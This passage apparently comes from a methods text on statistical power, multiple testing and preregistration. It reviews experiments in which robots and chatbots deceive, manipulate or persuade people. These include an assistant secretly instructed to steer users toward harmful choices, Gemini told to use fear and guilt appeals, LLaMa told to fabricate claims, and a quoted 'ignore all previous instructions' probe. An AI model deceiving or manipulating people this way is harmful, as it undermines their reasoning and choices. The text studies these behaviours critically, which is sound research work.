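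Schrum and colleagues tested whether the number of papers with Likert questionnaires changed over the four years of their audit and got a p-value of 0.60. With only four data points, the 95% interval for the correlation runs from about −0.98 to 0.91, so this nonsignificant result is compatible with either a strong decrease or a strong increase. They correctly wrote that the test failed to reject the null hypothesis and did not claim that there was no trend.

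A related mistake is to conclude that two effects differ because only one is significant. Suppose an apology has a d of 0.5 among students (p = 0.01) and 0.2 among warehouse workers (p = 0.32), with 50 people per group in each population. The effects differ by 0.3 (p = 0.29), so the study provides little evidence that students respond more. Similarly, in the tangram experiment by Tabatabaei and colleagues, the nonsignificant result after a freeze does not by itself show that speaking works less well after a freeze than after other failures.

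A researcher can use an equivalence test to show that an effect is too small to matter. She first chooses a range of effects that would be negligible. The smallest effect that mattered to the warehouse manager was a d of 0.3, so the range might be −0.3 to 0.3. She then runs two one-sided tests at the 5% level to test whether the effect is above −0.3 and whether it is below 0.3. If both are significant, she concludes that the effect lies within the range. Equivalently, she can check that the whole 90% confidence interval lies within the range.

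With 50 people per group and an observed d of 0.2, the 90% interval runs from about −0.13 to 0.53. It includes zero and extends past 0.3, so she has shown neither that the apology works nor that its effect is negligible. A study of this size could never show equivalence within 0.3, because its 90% interval extends about 0.33 on either side of any estimate. If the true effect is zero, she needs about 190 people per group for an 80% chance of showing equivalence.

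An effect can also be both significant and negligible. In the earlier example of 10,000 people per group and a d of 0.05, the interval excluded zero but lay far inside the range from −0.3 to 0.3. Whether an effect counts as negligible depends on that range, so a researcher who chose it after seeing her data could make almost any small effect look negligible.

### What papers at CHI report

Readers can only make these judgements if papers report the size of each effect and its uncertainty. About half of the CHI papers that Ortloff and colleagues reviewed manually gave a standardized effect size, but a paper with dozens of tests counted even if it gave only one effect size. In the 25 papers they used to check GPT-4o's accuracy, 438 of the 528 tests (83%) had no standardized effect size.

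Interpreting the size of an effect is even less common. Of the 57 papers from 2023 with conventional tests, ten described an effect as small or large, and only two of those cited a source for the label. Fifteen of the 57 gave no averages, counts or other descriptive statistics alongside any of their tests. Without these, a reader cannot work out how many points on a trust scale separated the groups.

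Besançon and Dragicevic searched the text of all 4,234 papers from CHI 2010 to 2018. The share that reported a confidence interval rose from 6% to 15%. These percentages include papers with no statistics, but over the whole period only about 16% of papers that reported p-values also reported an interval. The share that used the language of statistical significance stayed at around 50%.

The search could only measure how common the language of significance is, because calling a result significant is not an error in itself. Besançon and Dragicevic object to sorting results into effects and non-effects, which gives p-values of 0.04 and 0.06 opposite meanings although the evidence is almost the same. They acknowledge that some methodologists still support a cut-off, including some who want a stricter one. In *Is Once Enough?*, Hornbæk, Sander and colleagues (2014) found the same habit among researchers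 replicating HCI studies, who usually asked whether they had confirmed the earlier finding and rarely analysed effect sizes.

Better reporting does not necessarily change how researchers interpret their results. Besançon and Dragicevic found significance language in 80% of the papers that gave only exact p-values, and in 94% of those that reported both p-values and confidence intervals. The figure was 35% for papers that reported intervals alone, but there were only 62 of these, and the researchers who wrote them had probably already decided to avoid yes-or-no conclusions.

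## Experiments in which machines deceive or manipulate people

Small samples, uncorrected tests and miscounted answers also affect experiments in which a machine deliberately misleads people. No published audit appears to measure how common these problems are, so the tables below compare nine experiments on deception, manipulation, persuasion and broken trust. The experiments had between 14 and 76,977 participants, and each reports enough information to estimate the smallest effect it could detect. They are not a random sample, so they show how much such studies differ but not what is typical.

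Several of these experiments use robots. In *I don't believe you* (Sebo, Krishnamurthi and Scassellati, 2019), a robot broke a promise during a competitive game and then either apologised or denied it. *Trust regulation in Social Robotics* (2023) measured people's trust before and after a small humanoid robot damaged it. In an experiment reported in Neuroscience News' *Robot Deception*, 498 people each read one of three stories, in which a robot lied, hid an ability or pretended to have one. In *Too good to be true* (2024), a human or a robot offered people a cookie, with or without two dollars, and the researchers concluded that people refuse robots' gifts because they infer bad intentions.

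The other experiments use chatbots. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) tested whether a chatbot can pass as a person. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025), people were given an assistant with a hidden aim. The largest of these experiments, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), measured how far chatbots shift political opinions. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested whether people resist a chatbot better if they know it is trying to persuade them.

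*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) defines persuasion as any attempt to change what people believe or do. It defines manipulation as persuasion that bypasses or undermines their reasoning, and deception as manipulation that deliberately causes false beliefs.

The first table gives the smallest effect each study could detect with 80% power when comparing two conditions, without correction for multiple tests.

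| Study | People | Conditions | People per condition | Smallest detectable effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Trust regulation in Social Robotics* | 14 | 5 stages, same people | 14 | d = 0.81 |
| Sebo and colleagues | 82 | 4 | about 20 | d = 0.9 |
| *Too good to be true* (in person) | about 190, planned | 4 | 48 | d = 0.58 |
| Sabour and colleagues | 233 | 6 | 37 to 41 | d = 0.64 |
| Jones and Bergen | 284 | 6 AI systems | 254 games for the best system | 9 points above or below 50% |
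| Neuroscience News | 498 | 3 | about 166 | d = 0.31 |
| *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* | 1,500, planned | 3 (inferred) | 500 | d = 0.13, allowing for starting attitudes |
| Akbulut and colleagues | 10,101 | 3 in each of 3 domains | about 1,000 to 1,200 | 6 to 9 points for beliefs, 4 to 6 for actions |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | 76,977 | many combinations | varies | 0.3 points out of 100, for personalisation |

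The second table covers the four studies with the most complete published results. The intervals for the first three come from their published counts.

| Study | Outcomes | Preregistered | Correction | Main estimate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sabour and colleagues | Choices and ratings | None mentioned | Bonferroni | 33 points more harmful switches after financial advice (12 to 54) |
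| Jones and Bergen | Which of two partners is human | Yes | None mentioned | Interrogators chose GPT-4.5 in 73% of games (67% to 78%) |
| Akbulut and colleagues | 4 in each domain | None mentioned | Benjamini-Hochberg | 32 points more people with strengthened investment beliefs (27 to 37) |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Opinion from 0 to 100 | Yes | None mentioned in the main text | Prompting for facts adds 2.3 points (1.8 to 2.8) |

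### Planning the sample

Researchers who expect a large effect recruit few people. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024) tested AI-written phishing emails tailored to their recipients. The researchers assumed a "large" effect, calculated that they needed 100 to 125 people and used 101. Even with only two groups, a sample of 101 gives 80% power only for effects of about 0.56 or more (Cohen's d). That may be enough to show that a tailored email works much better than a generic one, but not to rank two convincing emails.

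For the in-person part of *Too good to be true*, the researchers simulated 13,000 data sets based on an earlier on-screen version of the study and found that they needed about 48 people per condition. Simulation works well for complicated designs, but any exaggeration in the earlier result carries over into the simulated data.

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* planned for 1,500 people and a small effect (d = 0.20). With alpha set at 2.5% to approximate Holm's correction, the calculated power was 97.8% for each planned persuasion contrast, which is what three groups of 500 would give. Power is this high partly because the study asked for people's attitudes beforehand, which the researchers expected to explain 45% of the variance in attitudes afterwards. Without that adjustment, they would have needed about 909 people per group for the same power. They also planned an equivalence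 test, with 89.4% power if the true effect was zero.

### Fourteen people and a small humanoid

*Trust regulation in Social Robotics* reports an experiment at the University of Southern Denmark in which volunteers filled in a trust questionnaire after each of five stages with a robot. In one stage the robot violated their trust, and in the last it tried to repair the damage. The researchers excluded ten of the 24 participants because of technical problems with the robot. The exclusions raised the smallest change the researchers could detect with 80% power from a d of about 0.60 to 0.81.

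Moral trust, which covers qualities such as sincerity, fell significantly after the violation (p = 0.003). Overall trust was significantly higher after the repair than after the violation (p = 0.01). The researchers concluded that they had damaged and repaired trust.

The five stages form ten pairs, and the paper mentions at least four scores: overall trust, performance trust, moral trust and benevolence. This allows at least 40 comparisons. If the p-values are uncorrected, a Bonferroni correction for the ten pairs on one score lowers the significance threshold to 0.005. The fall in moral trust is significant at that threshold, but the repair is not. Neither is significant at 0.00125, the threshold for 40 comparisons. If the researchers had chosen only these two comparisons in advance, the threshold would be 0.025 and both would be significant.

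The paper also reports no significant change in performance trust after the violation (p = 0.07). With 14 participants, this is weak evidence that their trust in the robot's competence was unchanged, or that moral trust fell further than performance trust.

### An assistant with a hidden aim

Sabour and colleagues had 233 people discuss three hypothetical decisions with an assistant built on GPT-4o. Some participants chose products, such as a fitness tracker, and others chose how to handle emotional problems, such as a conflict with a friend. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones. One harmful product resembled an online scam, and another had a low price but an expensive subscription. Participants rated the options before and after chatting with the assistant for at least ten turns.

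A neutral assistant tried to help people, a manipulative one had instructions to steer them towards a particular harmful option, and a third had those instructions and also a list of psychological tactics. In the financial decisions, people switched to a harmful option 28% of the time with the neutral assistant, 61% with the manipulative one and 60% with the one with tactics. In the emotional decisions, the figures were 13%, 42% and 42%. The abstract gives the neutral assistant's financial figure as 36%, without explaining the difference.

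The tests behind these comparisons treat 699 answers from 233 people as independent. If each person's three answers always agreed, they would carry no more information than one. In that worst case, the financial comparison between the manipulative and neutral assistants would have a p-value of about 0.01 after the researchers' Bonferroni correction, so the main result would still be statistically significant. With the abstract's figures, the p-value would be about 0.06. But that assumption is extreme, and a separate model in the paper, with a random term for each person and each scenario, also shows strong effects in both domains. The conclusion that a hidden aim led people to worse choices is sound for these scenarios.

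The evidence that psychological tactics add nothing is much weaker. The two manipulative assistants differed by 2 percentage points in the financial decisions, with a corrected p-value of 1.00. Bonferroni's method multiplies each p-value by the number of tests and caps the result at 1, so this value does not prove that the assistants were equally effective. Allowing for the worst-case overlap between answers, the interval for the difference runs from 20 points in favour of the tactics to 24 points against them.

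Sabour and colleagues also looked for traits that make people easier to manipulate. They write that greater trust in AI led to more harmful financial decisions (p = 0.09) and that unemployed people were more likely to make them (p = 0.08). Neither result is significant, even before correcting for multiple comparisons, and the model has more than a dozen predictors. The study offers little evidence on whether trusting AI makes people more vulnerable to manipulation by it.

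### A chatbot that passes as human

In Jones and Bergen's Turing test, an interrogator exchanged messages with a person and an AI system at the same time for up to five minutes, then had to say which was human. The researchers ran the test with 126 psychology students and then with 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays research participants, for a total of 1,023 games.

The most successful system was GPT-4.5 instructed to act like an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang. Interrogators chose it over the real person in 73% of games. They chose ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, in 23%.

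By the usual criterion, a machine passes if interrogators can't reliably tell it from a person, so it could pass because the study was too small or the interrogators were inattentive. Jones and Bergen acknowledge this and included ELIZA partly to show that their interrogators could spot a weak imitation. The problem remains for Meta's LLaMa-3.1, which students judged to be the human in 49 of 108 games. The confidence interval runs from 36% to 55%, so the students may have been guessing or may have been moderately good at recognising it. The paper gives a p-value of 0.08 for this result, but the reported z-score of −0.96 corresponds to about 0.17 in a one-sided test.

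Interrogators in both groups chose GPT-4.5 significantly more than half the time, so this result doesn't rely on a failure to find a difference. The p-values are small enough to remain significant after correction for dozens of tests. Each interrogator met this version of GPT-4.5 at most once, so its games come from different interrogators. The researchers had picked the models and the prompt in an earlier study of seven models and five prompts. Picking the winner from the same games used to estimate its success would probably have made the estimate too high.

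Running the test on two groups also showed which results depend on the participants. With the same kind of persona, LLaMa won 65% of its games on Prolific and 45% among students, a difference of 19 points (95% interval 7 to 32) that the combined figure of 56% does not show. Students may have been better judges because they could ask about campus life, although the prompts also differed slightly between the groups.

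Interrogators did best when they said something strange or typed a command such as "ignore all previous instructions". Few tried either strategy. The researchers also didn't assign strategies at random, so people who were already better at spotting AI may have been more likely to think of these two.

### Political persuasion with 76,977 people

Hackenburg and colleagues ran three experiments with British adults between December 2024 and May 2025. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, talked to a chatbot that argued for it, and rated their agreement again. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The researchers randomly varied the AI model, its training, its rhetorical strategy and whether it had information about the participant. On average, a conversation moved opinions by 9.4 points.

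A few hundred people would be enough to detect a shift of that size, but a sample of tens of thousands makes it possible to compare the techniques that produce it. A chatbot instructed to present facts and evidence moved people 2.3 points further than one told simply to be as persuasive as possible. Personalisation added only 0.4 points (0.2 to 0.6).

Akbulut and colleagues say earlier findings on personalisation conflict, partly because studies define it differently. Low power may be another reason. A study with a hundredth of the participants, about 770, would have had roughly 7% power to detect a gain of 0.4 points. If its result had been significant, it would have overstated the gain about sixfold on average.

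The paper's main text mentions no correction for its many tests, but this matters little for the central results. Even the small effect of personalisation would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for several hundred tests. To avoid exaggerating the effect of the most persuasive combination of techniques, the researchers predicted how well each combination would work from data that excluded it. They then measured the effect of the 500 conversations with the highest predictions, which moved opinions by 15.9 points.

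The precision of some of the study's estimates depends on how many models or strategies the researchers tested, so adding participants helps less. Strategies that produced more factual claims also tended to persuade more, with a correlation of 0.76, but the interval is wide (0.05 to 0.99) because the researchers tested only eight strategies. Among models that companies had tuned themselves, the interval for the effect of a tenfold increase in computing power on persuasion runs from −1.2 to +1.9 points, based on only a handful of models.

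The researchers tested deception directly in one condition by telling a version of LLaMa to use fabricated information. It was slightly less persuasive than the version told to present facts, by 0.7 points (p = 0.157). The confidence interval runs from about −1.7 to +0.3, which rules out all but a tiny advantage from the instruction to fabricate. But that instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so the result is weak evidence about how persuasive a chatbot that lied much more often would be.

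### Manipulation in three countries

Akbulut and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants considered a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. Two versions of the model had the same covert goal, but only one had instructions to use manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear or guilt. The control group read a set of one-sided cards instead of talking to an AI.

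The researchers counted a belief as strengthened if a person who was neutral or already leaned towards the promoted option moved at least halfway from their starting point to full agreement. The odds ratio in the table compares the odds of this happening with the manipulative AI and with the cards. A ratio of 1 means no difference.

| Domain | Strengthened by cards | Strengthened by manipulative AI | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
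|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 17% | 49% | 4.8 (3.7 to 6.2) |
| Public policy | 47% | 56% | 1.5 (1.2 to 1.8) |
| Health | 58% | 59% | 1.0 (0.8 to 1.3) |

The AI strengthened beliefs least often in finance and most often in health, but Akbulut and colleagues describe its manipulation as highly effective in finance and least effective in health. Their odds ratios, which compare the AI with the cards, reverse the order because the finance cards persuaded very few people and the health cards persuaded most. The researchers note that the health cards were unusually effective, perhaps because they took the form of customer reviews. A larger sample would give a more precise estimate of the gap between the AI and the cards, but the ranking of the domains would still depend on how well the cards were written.

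The claim that manipulation differs between countries has another weakness. The researchers found significant differences between India and the other two countries in 22 of 24 comparisons, but these tests pooled participants from all three conditions. People in India might answer differently from people in the other countries regardless of whether they talk to an AI or read cards. To show that AI has a different effect in India, the researchers would need to test the interaction between country and condition.

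The model used manipulative techniques in 30% of its replies when explicitly instructed to manipulate and in 9% without that instruction, but the instruction produced significantly more belief change on only 3 of the 12 outcomes. The team also tested how individual techniques correlated with belief change and found that appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less of it. They did not correct these tests for multiple comparisons, and the model may have used such appeals more on people who were already resisting. An AI system labelled the techniques, with 95% accuracy on clear examples but only 57% on a set of difficult ones.

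### What large samples establish and leave open

The largest experiments establish that talking with a chatbot for a few minutes can change what many people say they believe, and that it does so more than reading a single AI-written message. Hackenburg and colleagues found that conversation was 41% more persuasive than a message for GPT-4o and 52% more for GPT-4.5. It is less clear whether AI persuades better than people do. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants and concluded that AI can match humans, but that its persuasiveness depends heavily on how people set it up.

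Most of this evidence comes from single short sessions. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again a month after they had talked with GPT-4o for about nine minutes, between 36% and 42% of the conversation's effect remained. This suggests that one conversation can have a lasting effect, but it doesn't show what happens when someone talks to the same chatbot every day for a year.

Participants also know they are in a study. This could make the effects look too large, because people paid to discuss politics with a chatbot may listen more patiently than they would at home. It could also make the effects look too small if participants suspect the chatbot has an agenda. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* found that disclosing a chatbot's intent to persuade makes it less persuasive. A larger sample from the same website would not show which influence is stronger.

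People's answers may also differ from their actions. A participant who has just heard ten minutes of argument may move a slider out of politeness. In the policy experiments by Akbulut and colleagues, the manipulative AI strengthened beliefs 9 percentage points more often than the cards did, but it raised donations to a supposed campaign group only from 12% to 15%, a difference that was not significant after correction. In finance, 62% of people in the manipulative condition invested a small bonus, against 52% in the control group. However, they were investing in the allocation they had just chosen, so this partly measures confidence in their own decision.

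Results for one AI model can become outdated quickly. Hackenburg and colleagues tested two versions of GPT-4o, released about seven months apart, and the newer one moved opinions 3.5 points further. That is a larger gain than they predict from using a hundred times as much computing power to train a model. The experiments with GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 therefore show what was possible in early 2025, but don't set an upper limit for later systems.

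Online participants can now have an AI system write their answers. If 10% of the responses came from software that ignored the experiment, a true shift of 10 points would be measured as 9. Software that reacts to the chatbot's arguments would be worse, because the researchers would be measuring how one AI system influences another. Hackenburg and colleagues screened participants with a short writing task, and Jones and Bergen blocked pasting. These measures make cheating less convenient, but an AI system that can operate a browser could get past both. Recruiting more people from the same source would not change the share of such answers.

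Ethical limits keep researchers from testing the most serious harms. Sabour and colleagues excluded people with physical or mental illnesses to protect them, so their results leave out some of the people who may be easiest to manipulate. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), every participant the AI had tried to convince of a conspiracy theory received a correction before leaving. The study can show that the AI changed people's beliefs, but not how long the change would have lasted without the correction.

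## Decisions made after seeing the data, and preregistration

A preregistration is a dated public record of a study's hypotheses, sample size and planned analysis. Researchers file it before they collect the data so that readers can check what they chose in advance. Jones and Bergen preregistered their Turing test, and Hackenburg and colleagues preregistered their persuasion experiments.

### How an honest researcher gets below 0.05

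Suppose the gap in the original parcel experiment had been 0.44 points instead of 0.6. With 30 people per group, the p-value is 0.09. The researcher rereads her notes and finds that one man in the silent group, whose trust score was 6.5, told her the robot's mistake looked staged. She excludes him because someone who thinks a mistake is staged has no reason to trust the robot less. The gap grows to 0.51 and the p-value falls to 0.047.

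Her reason for excluding him is good, and she ran only two tests, but her false-positive rate is no longer 5% because her exclusion rule depended on the results. If the first p-value had been 0.03, she would probably not have gone back to her notes. If excluding him had raised the p-value, she might have decided that his remark didn't matter.

She could also define trust as the reliability rating, the competence rating or the average of the two. She could adjust for age, or look separately at people who had used a robot before and people who hadn't. If those two groups are the same size, testing everyone and then each group gives her an 11.5% chance of at least one false positive.

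In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) call such choices "researcher degrees of freedom". They simulated experiments in which the treatment had no effect, starting with 20 people per group, and counted how often at least one analysis was significant at the 5% level.

| What the researcher is free to do | False-positive rate |
|---|---|
| A. Use either of two related outcomes, or their average | 9.5% |
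| B. Add 10 people per group if the first result is not significant | 7.7% |
| C. Adjust for gender, or test whether the effect differs by gender | 11.7% |
| D. Run three conditions and report any two, or all three | 12.6% |
| A and B | 14.4% |
| A, B and C | 30.9% |
| All four | 60.7% |

The first row describes the parcel researcher if her two ratings correlate at 0.5. A stricter significance level doesn't solve the problem, since combining all four choices still gives a false-positive rate of 21.5% at the 1% level. The simulations also left out decisions about which data to exclude, for which conventions are loose. In about 30 psychology articles, Simmons and colleagues found that the cut-off for a "too fast" reaction ranged from 100 to 300 milliseconds.

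They also used these freedoms in a real experiment. Twenty students listened to either the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" or an instrumental track and then gave their date of birth. After the researchers adjusted for the age of each student's father, those who had heard the Beatles were nearly a year and a half younger (p = 0.040).

*False-Positive Psychology* describes a researcher who would accept almost any significant result. *Research Practices that can Prevent an Inflation of False-positive Rates* argues that the inflation shrinks, sometimes substantially, when researchers have explicit hypotheses beforehand and repeat the experiment within the same paper. If the researcher has predicted that apologies raise trust, a fall in trust doesn't count as success, and the false-positive rate drops from 61% to roughly 30%. Requiring the predicted result in two independent experiments lowers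 it to about 9%. This protection disappears if she leaves failed experiments out of the paper.

### Stopping when the result is significant

A researcher who tests her data after every few participants and stops as soon as p falls below 0.05 raises her false-positive rate. Early p-values fluctuate a lot, so she can stop when p is low by chance. According to *Sequential Analysis*, a chapter in an online statistics textbook, five evenly spaced looks at the data raise the false-positive rate from 5% to 14%, 100 looks to 37%, and 1,000 looks to 53%. In simulations by Simmons and colleagues, a researcher who started with 10 people per group and tested after each additional pair, up to 50 per group, got a false positive 22% of the time. They cite a survey in which about 70% of behavioural scientists admitted to looking at their results before deciding whether to collect more data.

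Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2018) quote a 2012 article that misread their earlier paper, citing it to defend a small sample on the grounds that an "unnecessarily large" one could have produced a false positive. A large sample doesn't make a false positive more likely if the researcher fixes its size in advance.

Researchers can look early without this problem if they use sequential analysis, which means planning the looks in advance and using a stricter threshold for each. Medical researchers do this routinely. The Pfizer–BioNTech COVID-19 vaccine trial, for example, had five planned analyses. *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* (Gluud and Thorlund, 2025) describes an early table of such thresholds. In that table, a researcher who plans ten looks has to use 1.07% at each to keep the overall false-positive rate at 5%. This is less strict than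 Bonferroni's 0.5%, because each look reuses the data from the previous ones.

The Pocock method uses the same threshold at every look, which is 2.94% for two looks and 2.21% for three. The O'Brien-Fleming method uses a very strict threshold at the first look and a looser one at each later look. With three looks, its thresholds are about 0.05%, 1.4% and 4.5%. It suits a researcher who mainly wants to check for unexpected problems and would stop early only for an overwhelming result.

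The parcel researcher might plan for up to 72 people per group, with one early look after 36 per group and Pocock's threshold at both the early and final analyses. If the true effect is medium (d = 0.5), she has about 80% power and needs 55 people per group on average, compared with 64 without the early look. If apologies have no effect, she will almost always need all 72. She can stop early only if she observes a d of at least 0.52, so if the true effect is 0.5, she will overestimate it whenever she stops early.

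### Hypotheses written after the results

Suppose the researcher runs the version with five conditions and four outcomes, and the clearest result is that people over 40 like the robot less after it denies its mistake. She had not thought about age until she saw this result. While writing the paper, she remembers a theory that older people value honesty more, and she writes the introduction as if she had predicted the result. Methodologists call this HARKing, short for "hypothesizing after the results are known".

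A researcher who notices a pattern in her data and then finds a theory to explain it may sincerely believe that she would have predicted it. But if she presents it as a prediction, readers will assume that it could have failed, when she would have found a theory for several other patterns too. A correction for multiple tests can't fix this, because nobody knows how many patterns she would have accepted. It is fine for her to report the pattern as a surprise, but she needs new participants to test it.

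### What a preregistration has to fix

*A Cross-Sectional Study of the Completeness of Preregistrations by Psychological Authors* checks plans for six things: the expected pattern of results, the measures, the sample size, the exclusion criteria, the analysis that tests each hypothesis, and a time stamp. The plan for an experiment with many conditions also needs a primary outcome, a short list of comparisons, and a correction that covers them. The parcel experiment with five conditions already has all three, and its plan might contain the following entries.

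| Decision | Entry in the plan |
|---|---|
| Primary outcome | The average of all eight trust items, which participants answer straight after the mistake |
| Comparison 1 | The four spoken responses together against silence. We expect more trust after a spoken response. |
| Comparison 2 | Apology against explanation. We make no prediction about which is better. |
| Tests and correction | Two-sided, each at 2.5%, with no covariates |
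| Exclusions | Only people whose robot breaks down in an unscripted way or who leave before the questionnaire. We replace them. |
| People who suspect that the mistake is staged | We keep them in the main analysis and also report the result without them. |
| Sample size | 80 people per condition, 400 in total, for 80% power to detect d = 0.5 in comparison 2 |
| Stopping rule | We stop at 400 people and compare no conditions before then. |
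| Everything else | Liking, willingness to work with the robot again, following its next recommendation, and all subgroups are exploratory. We report all of them. |

With this plan, the researcher decides what to do about the man with the score of 6.5 before she sees his data. A plan that said only "we will test whether the robot's response affects trust" would look similar in a list of preregistered studies, but it would let her compare any pair of conditions on any trust item.

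A researcher can still change a preregistered analysis if a question turns out to be ambiguous or the planned test doesn't suit the data, as long as she reports the change and, preferably, the results of both analyses.

### Registered reports and multiverse analysis

With an ordinary preregistration, journals can still reject a study because its results are dull. In a registered report, reviewers judge the research question and methods before the researcher collects data. If they approve, the journal commits to publishing the paper whatever the results, provided the researcher follows the plan. This removes much of the incentive to search for a significant result, and reviewers can ask for a larger sample while the researcher can still recruit one.

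In a multiverse analysis, the researcher lists every reasonable option for each choice that has no single right answer, runs every combination, and reports all the results. For example, three exclusion rules, three versions of the trust score, two choices about adjusting for age, and two statistical tests make 36 analyses. Simmons and colleagues recommend a small version, in which researchers who exclude participants or adjust for a covariate also report the result without that exclusion or adjustment.

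Comparing the results with and without the man who thought the mistake was staged is reassuring. The estimated gap is 0.44 (95% interval −0.08 to 0.96) with him and 0.51 (0.01 to 1.02) without him. The estimates are nearly the same, although only the second is significant. Both suggest that apologising helps, but the benefit could be tiny or zero.

All 36 analyses use the same 60 people, so 30 significant results among them would not be 30 independent pieces of evidence. The researcher also decides which analyses are reasonable, and she can hide that a result is fragile by leaving out the analyses in which it disappears. Listing the analysis options in the preregistration makes this harder.

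### How common these practices are

The best counts of preregistration come from human-computer interaction, a neighbouring field. For *Changes in Research Ethics, Openness, and Transparency in Empirical Studies*, Salehzadeh Niksirat, Goswami and colleagues (2023) read random samples of 118 papers from CHI 2017 and 127 from CHI 2022. None of the 2017 papers and seven (6%) of the 2022 papers were preregistered. Many CHI papers report only interviews or observations, but even if all seven were among the 78 papers from 2022 with quantitative data, they would make up only 9% of that group.

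Among papers with quantitative data, the share with available analysis code rose from 1% to 10%, and the share with available raw data rose from 1% to 12%. In January 2023, more than 300 journals accepted registered reports, but none was a human-computer interaction journal.

The samples were too small to detect modest changes. Salehzadeh Niksirat and colleagues based their sample size on a rise from 27.6% to 31%, but detecting a change that small with 80% power takes about 2,800 papers from each year, more than four times as many as CHI published in 2022. So their inconclusive results, such as the one for justifying sample sizes, don't rule out improvement.

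Moussaoui and colleagues audited *Human Factors* and found that most articles from 2020 to 2024 mentioned no transparency practices. Their audit also covered preregistration and the sharing of data or code.

Researchers give various reasons for not sharing or preregistering. *Transparency of CHI Research Artifacts*, a survey of people who published at CHI in 2018 and 2019, found that some misunderstood what sharing is for. About 21% of respondents said they shared raw data, more than Salehzadeh Niksirat and colleagues found in the 2022 papers. Only 34% of the people invited replied, and those who share data may have been more willing to answer. In *Embracing Transparency* (2024), 18 early-career researchers described a lack of incentives, training and time, and worries about privacy and intellectual property.

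In *On the Computational Reproducibility of Human-Computer Interaction* (2026), Iarygina, Hornbæk and Mottelson tried to reproduce the published results of every CHI paper that had shared both study data and analysis code. They fully succeeded for 49% of the papers. If about 10% of quantitative papers share code and half of those can be reproduced, an outsider could recompute the results of roughly one paper in twenty.

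This is a test of computational reproducibility, which means getting the same numbers from the same data. It is less demanding than replication, which requires new participants. A failure may be due to a missing file or a changed software version, and doesn't by itself show that the published numbers are wrong. Nor does a success show that they are right, since anyone could reproduce the parcel researcher's p-value of 0.047 if she shared her data without the excluded man.

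### Whether preregistration works

The evidence on this comes from psychology, much of it from a team led by the methodologist Olmo van den Akker. *The potential of preregistration in psychology* (van den Akker, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) compared the plans and papers of 300 studies. The plans often lacked details needed to carry out the study, and the papers often departed from them without saying so. Researchers were most precise and consistent about how they would measure their variables. Most of the discrepancies concerned data collection, statistical models and exclusions, the choices that cause most of the problems in the examples above.

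Some changes to a preregistered plan improve a study, so the problem is failing to disclose them. Salehzadeh Niksirat and colleagues preregistered a standard test for comparing proportions in their audit. That test is unreliable when proportions are close to zero, as many of theirs were, so they used a better method and listed the change among their deviations.

Researchers also change their hypotheses. Van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues (2023), in *Selective Hypothesis Reporting in Psychology*, compared 459 preregistrations with the resulting articles. They found that 52% of the studies left out at least one planned hypothesis, and that others added new ones. A reader who sees a preregistration badge and doesn't open the plan would miss these changes.

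*Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2023) is the most direct test of preregistration. It compared 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 related studies that were not. The preregistered studies more often included a power analysis and typically had larger samples. But they reported positive results just as often, their effects were no smaller, and they contained as many statistical errors. The team found no robust evidence that preregistration prevents researchers from searching for significant results or from HARKing (hypothesizing after the results are known).

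The similar share of positive results is weaker evidence than it seems, because larger samples also find more true effects. If half of all hypotheses are true, studies with 50% power and a 20% false-positive rate would get a positive result 35% of the time. Studies with 65% power and a 5% false-positive rate would too, but 93% of their positive results would be true, compared with 71% in the first group. The effect sizes are harder to explain away, since both larger samples and stricter analysis should make published effects smaller. Researchers also chose whether to preregister, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

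A preregistered plan lets readers check for changes only if it is specific and somebody reads it. *Olmo van den Akker*, a summary of his doctoral research by the graduate school IOPS, reports that more detailed templates led to more usable plans. It also suggests that registered reports may be more promising, which makes sense because reviewers have to read the plan before the study starts.

### A sceptical reader and a defence of field studies

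In *Why I don't trust most human-AI interaction experimental research*, Collins (2025) describes reading hundreds of experimental papers in search of ideas for his work on using AI to improve financial decisions. He found weak theories, small samples, flexible analyses and hardly any preregistration. Fewer than 10% of the papers had data in a public repository. When he emailed researchers for data and materials, about 20% sent them within a day, typically people in economics or business schools. Most of the others never replied.

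Collins is describing his own experience as a reader, and he doesn't say how he chose the papers or how many people he emailed. His figure for open data is close to the 12% at CHI 2022, but he sees no trend in the right direction, which conflicts with the improvement at CHI since 2017.

Collins doesn't expect a replication crisis in this field, because rebuilding another team's AI system and interface costs too much. He thinks practitioners will drop ideas that don't work. That may happen with a new way of displaying advice, which a company can test on its own users. It is less likely with a finding about deception, since a company has little reason to publish a test of whether its product misleads people. Collins starts from a "default of disbelief" and changes his mind only slightly after any single result. This is sensible for a surprising effect from a small study that wasn't preregistered,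 but too harsh for a large preregistered experiment such as the one on political persuasion.

Kerstin Fischer, who studies how people interact with robots, worries about the opposite mistake. *Effect confirmed, patient dead* (Fischer, 2020) responds to a primer on HRI experiments by Hoffman and Zhao, whose example has 64 participants per condition. She points out that many workplaces don't have 64 employees and that a school class has 20 to 30 children. Researchers who need such numbers will stay in the laboratory, where the volunteers tend to be interested in technology and know they are safe. She also doubts that replicability is the field's most urgent problem. In her view, many controlled studies would fail to replicate with other people, tasks or framings anyway, because researchers don't yet understand how much these matter.

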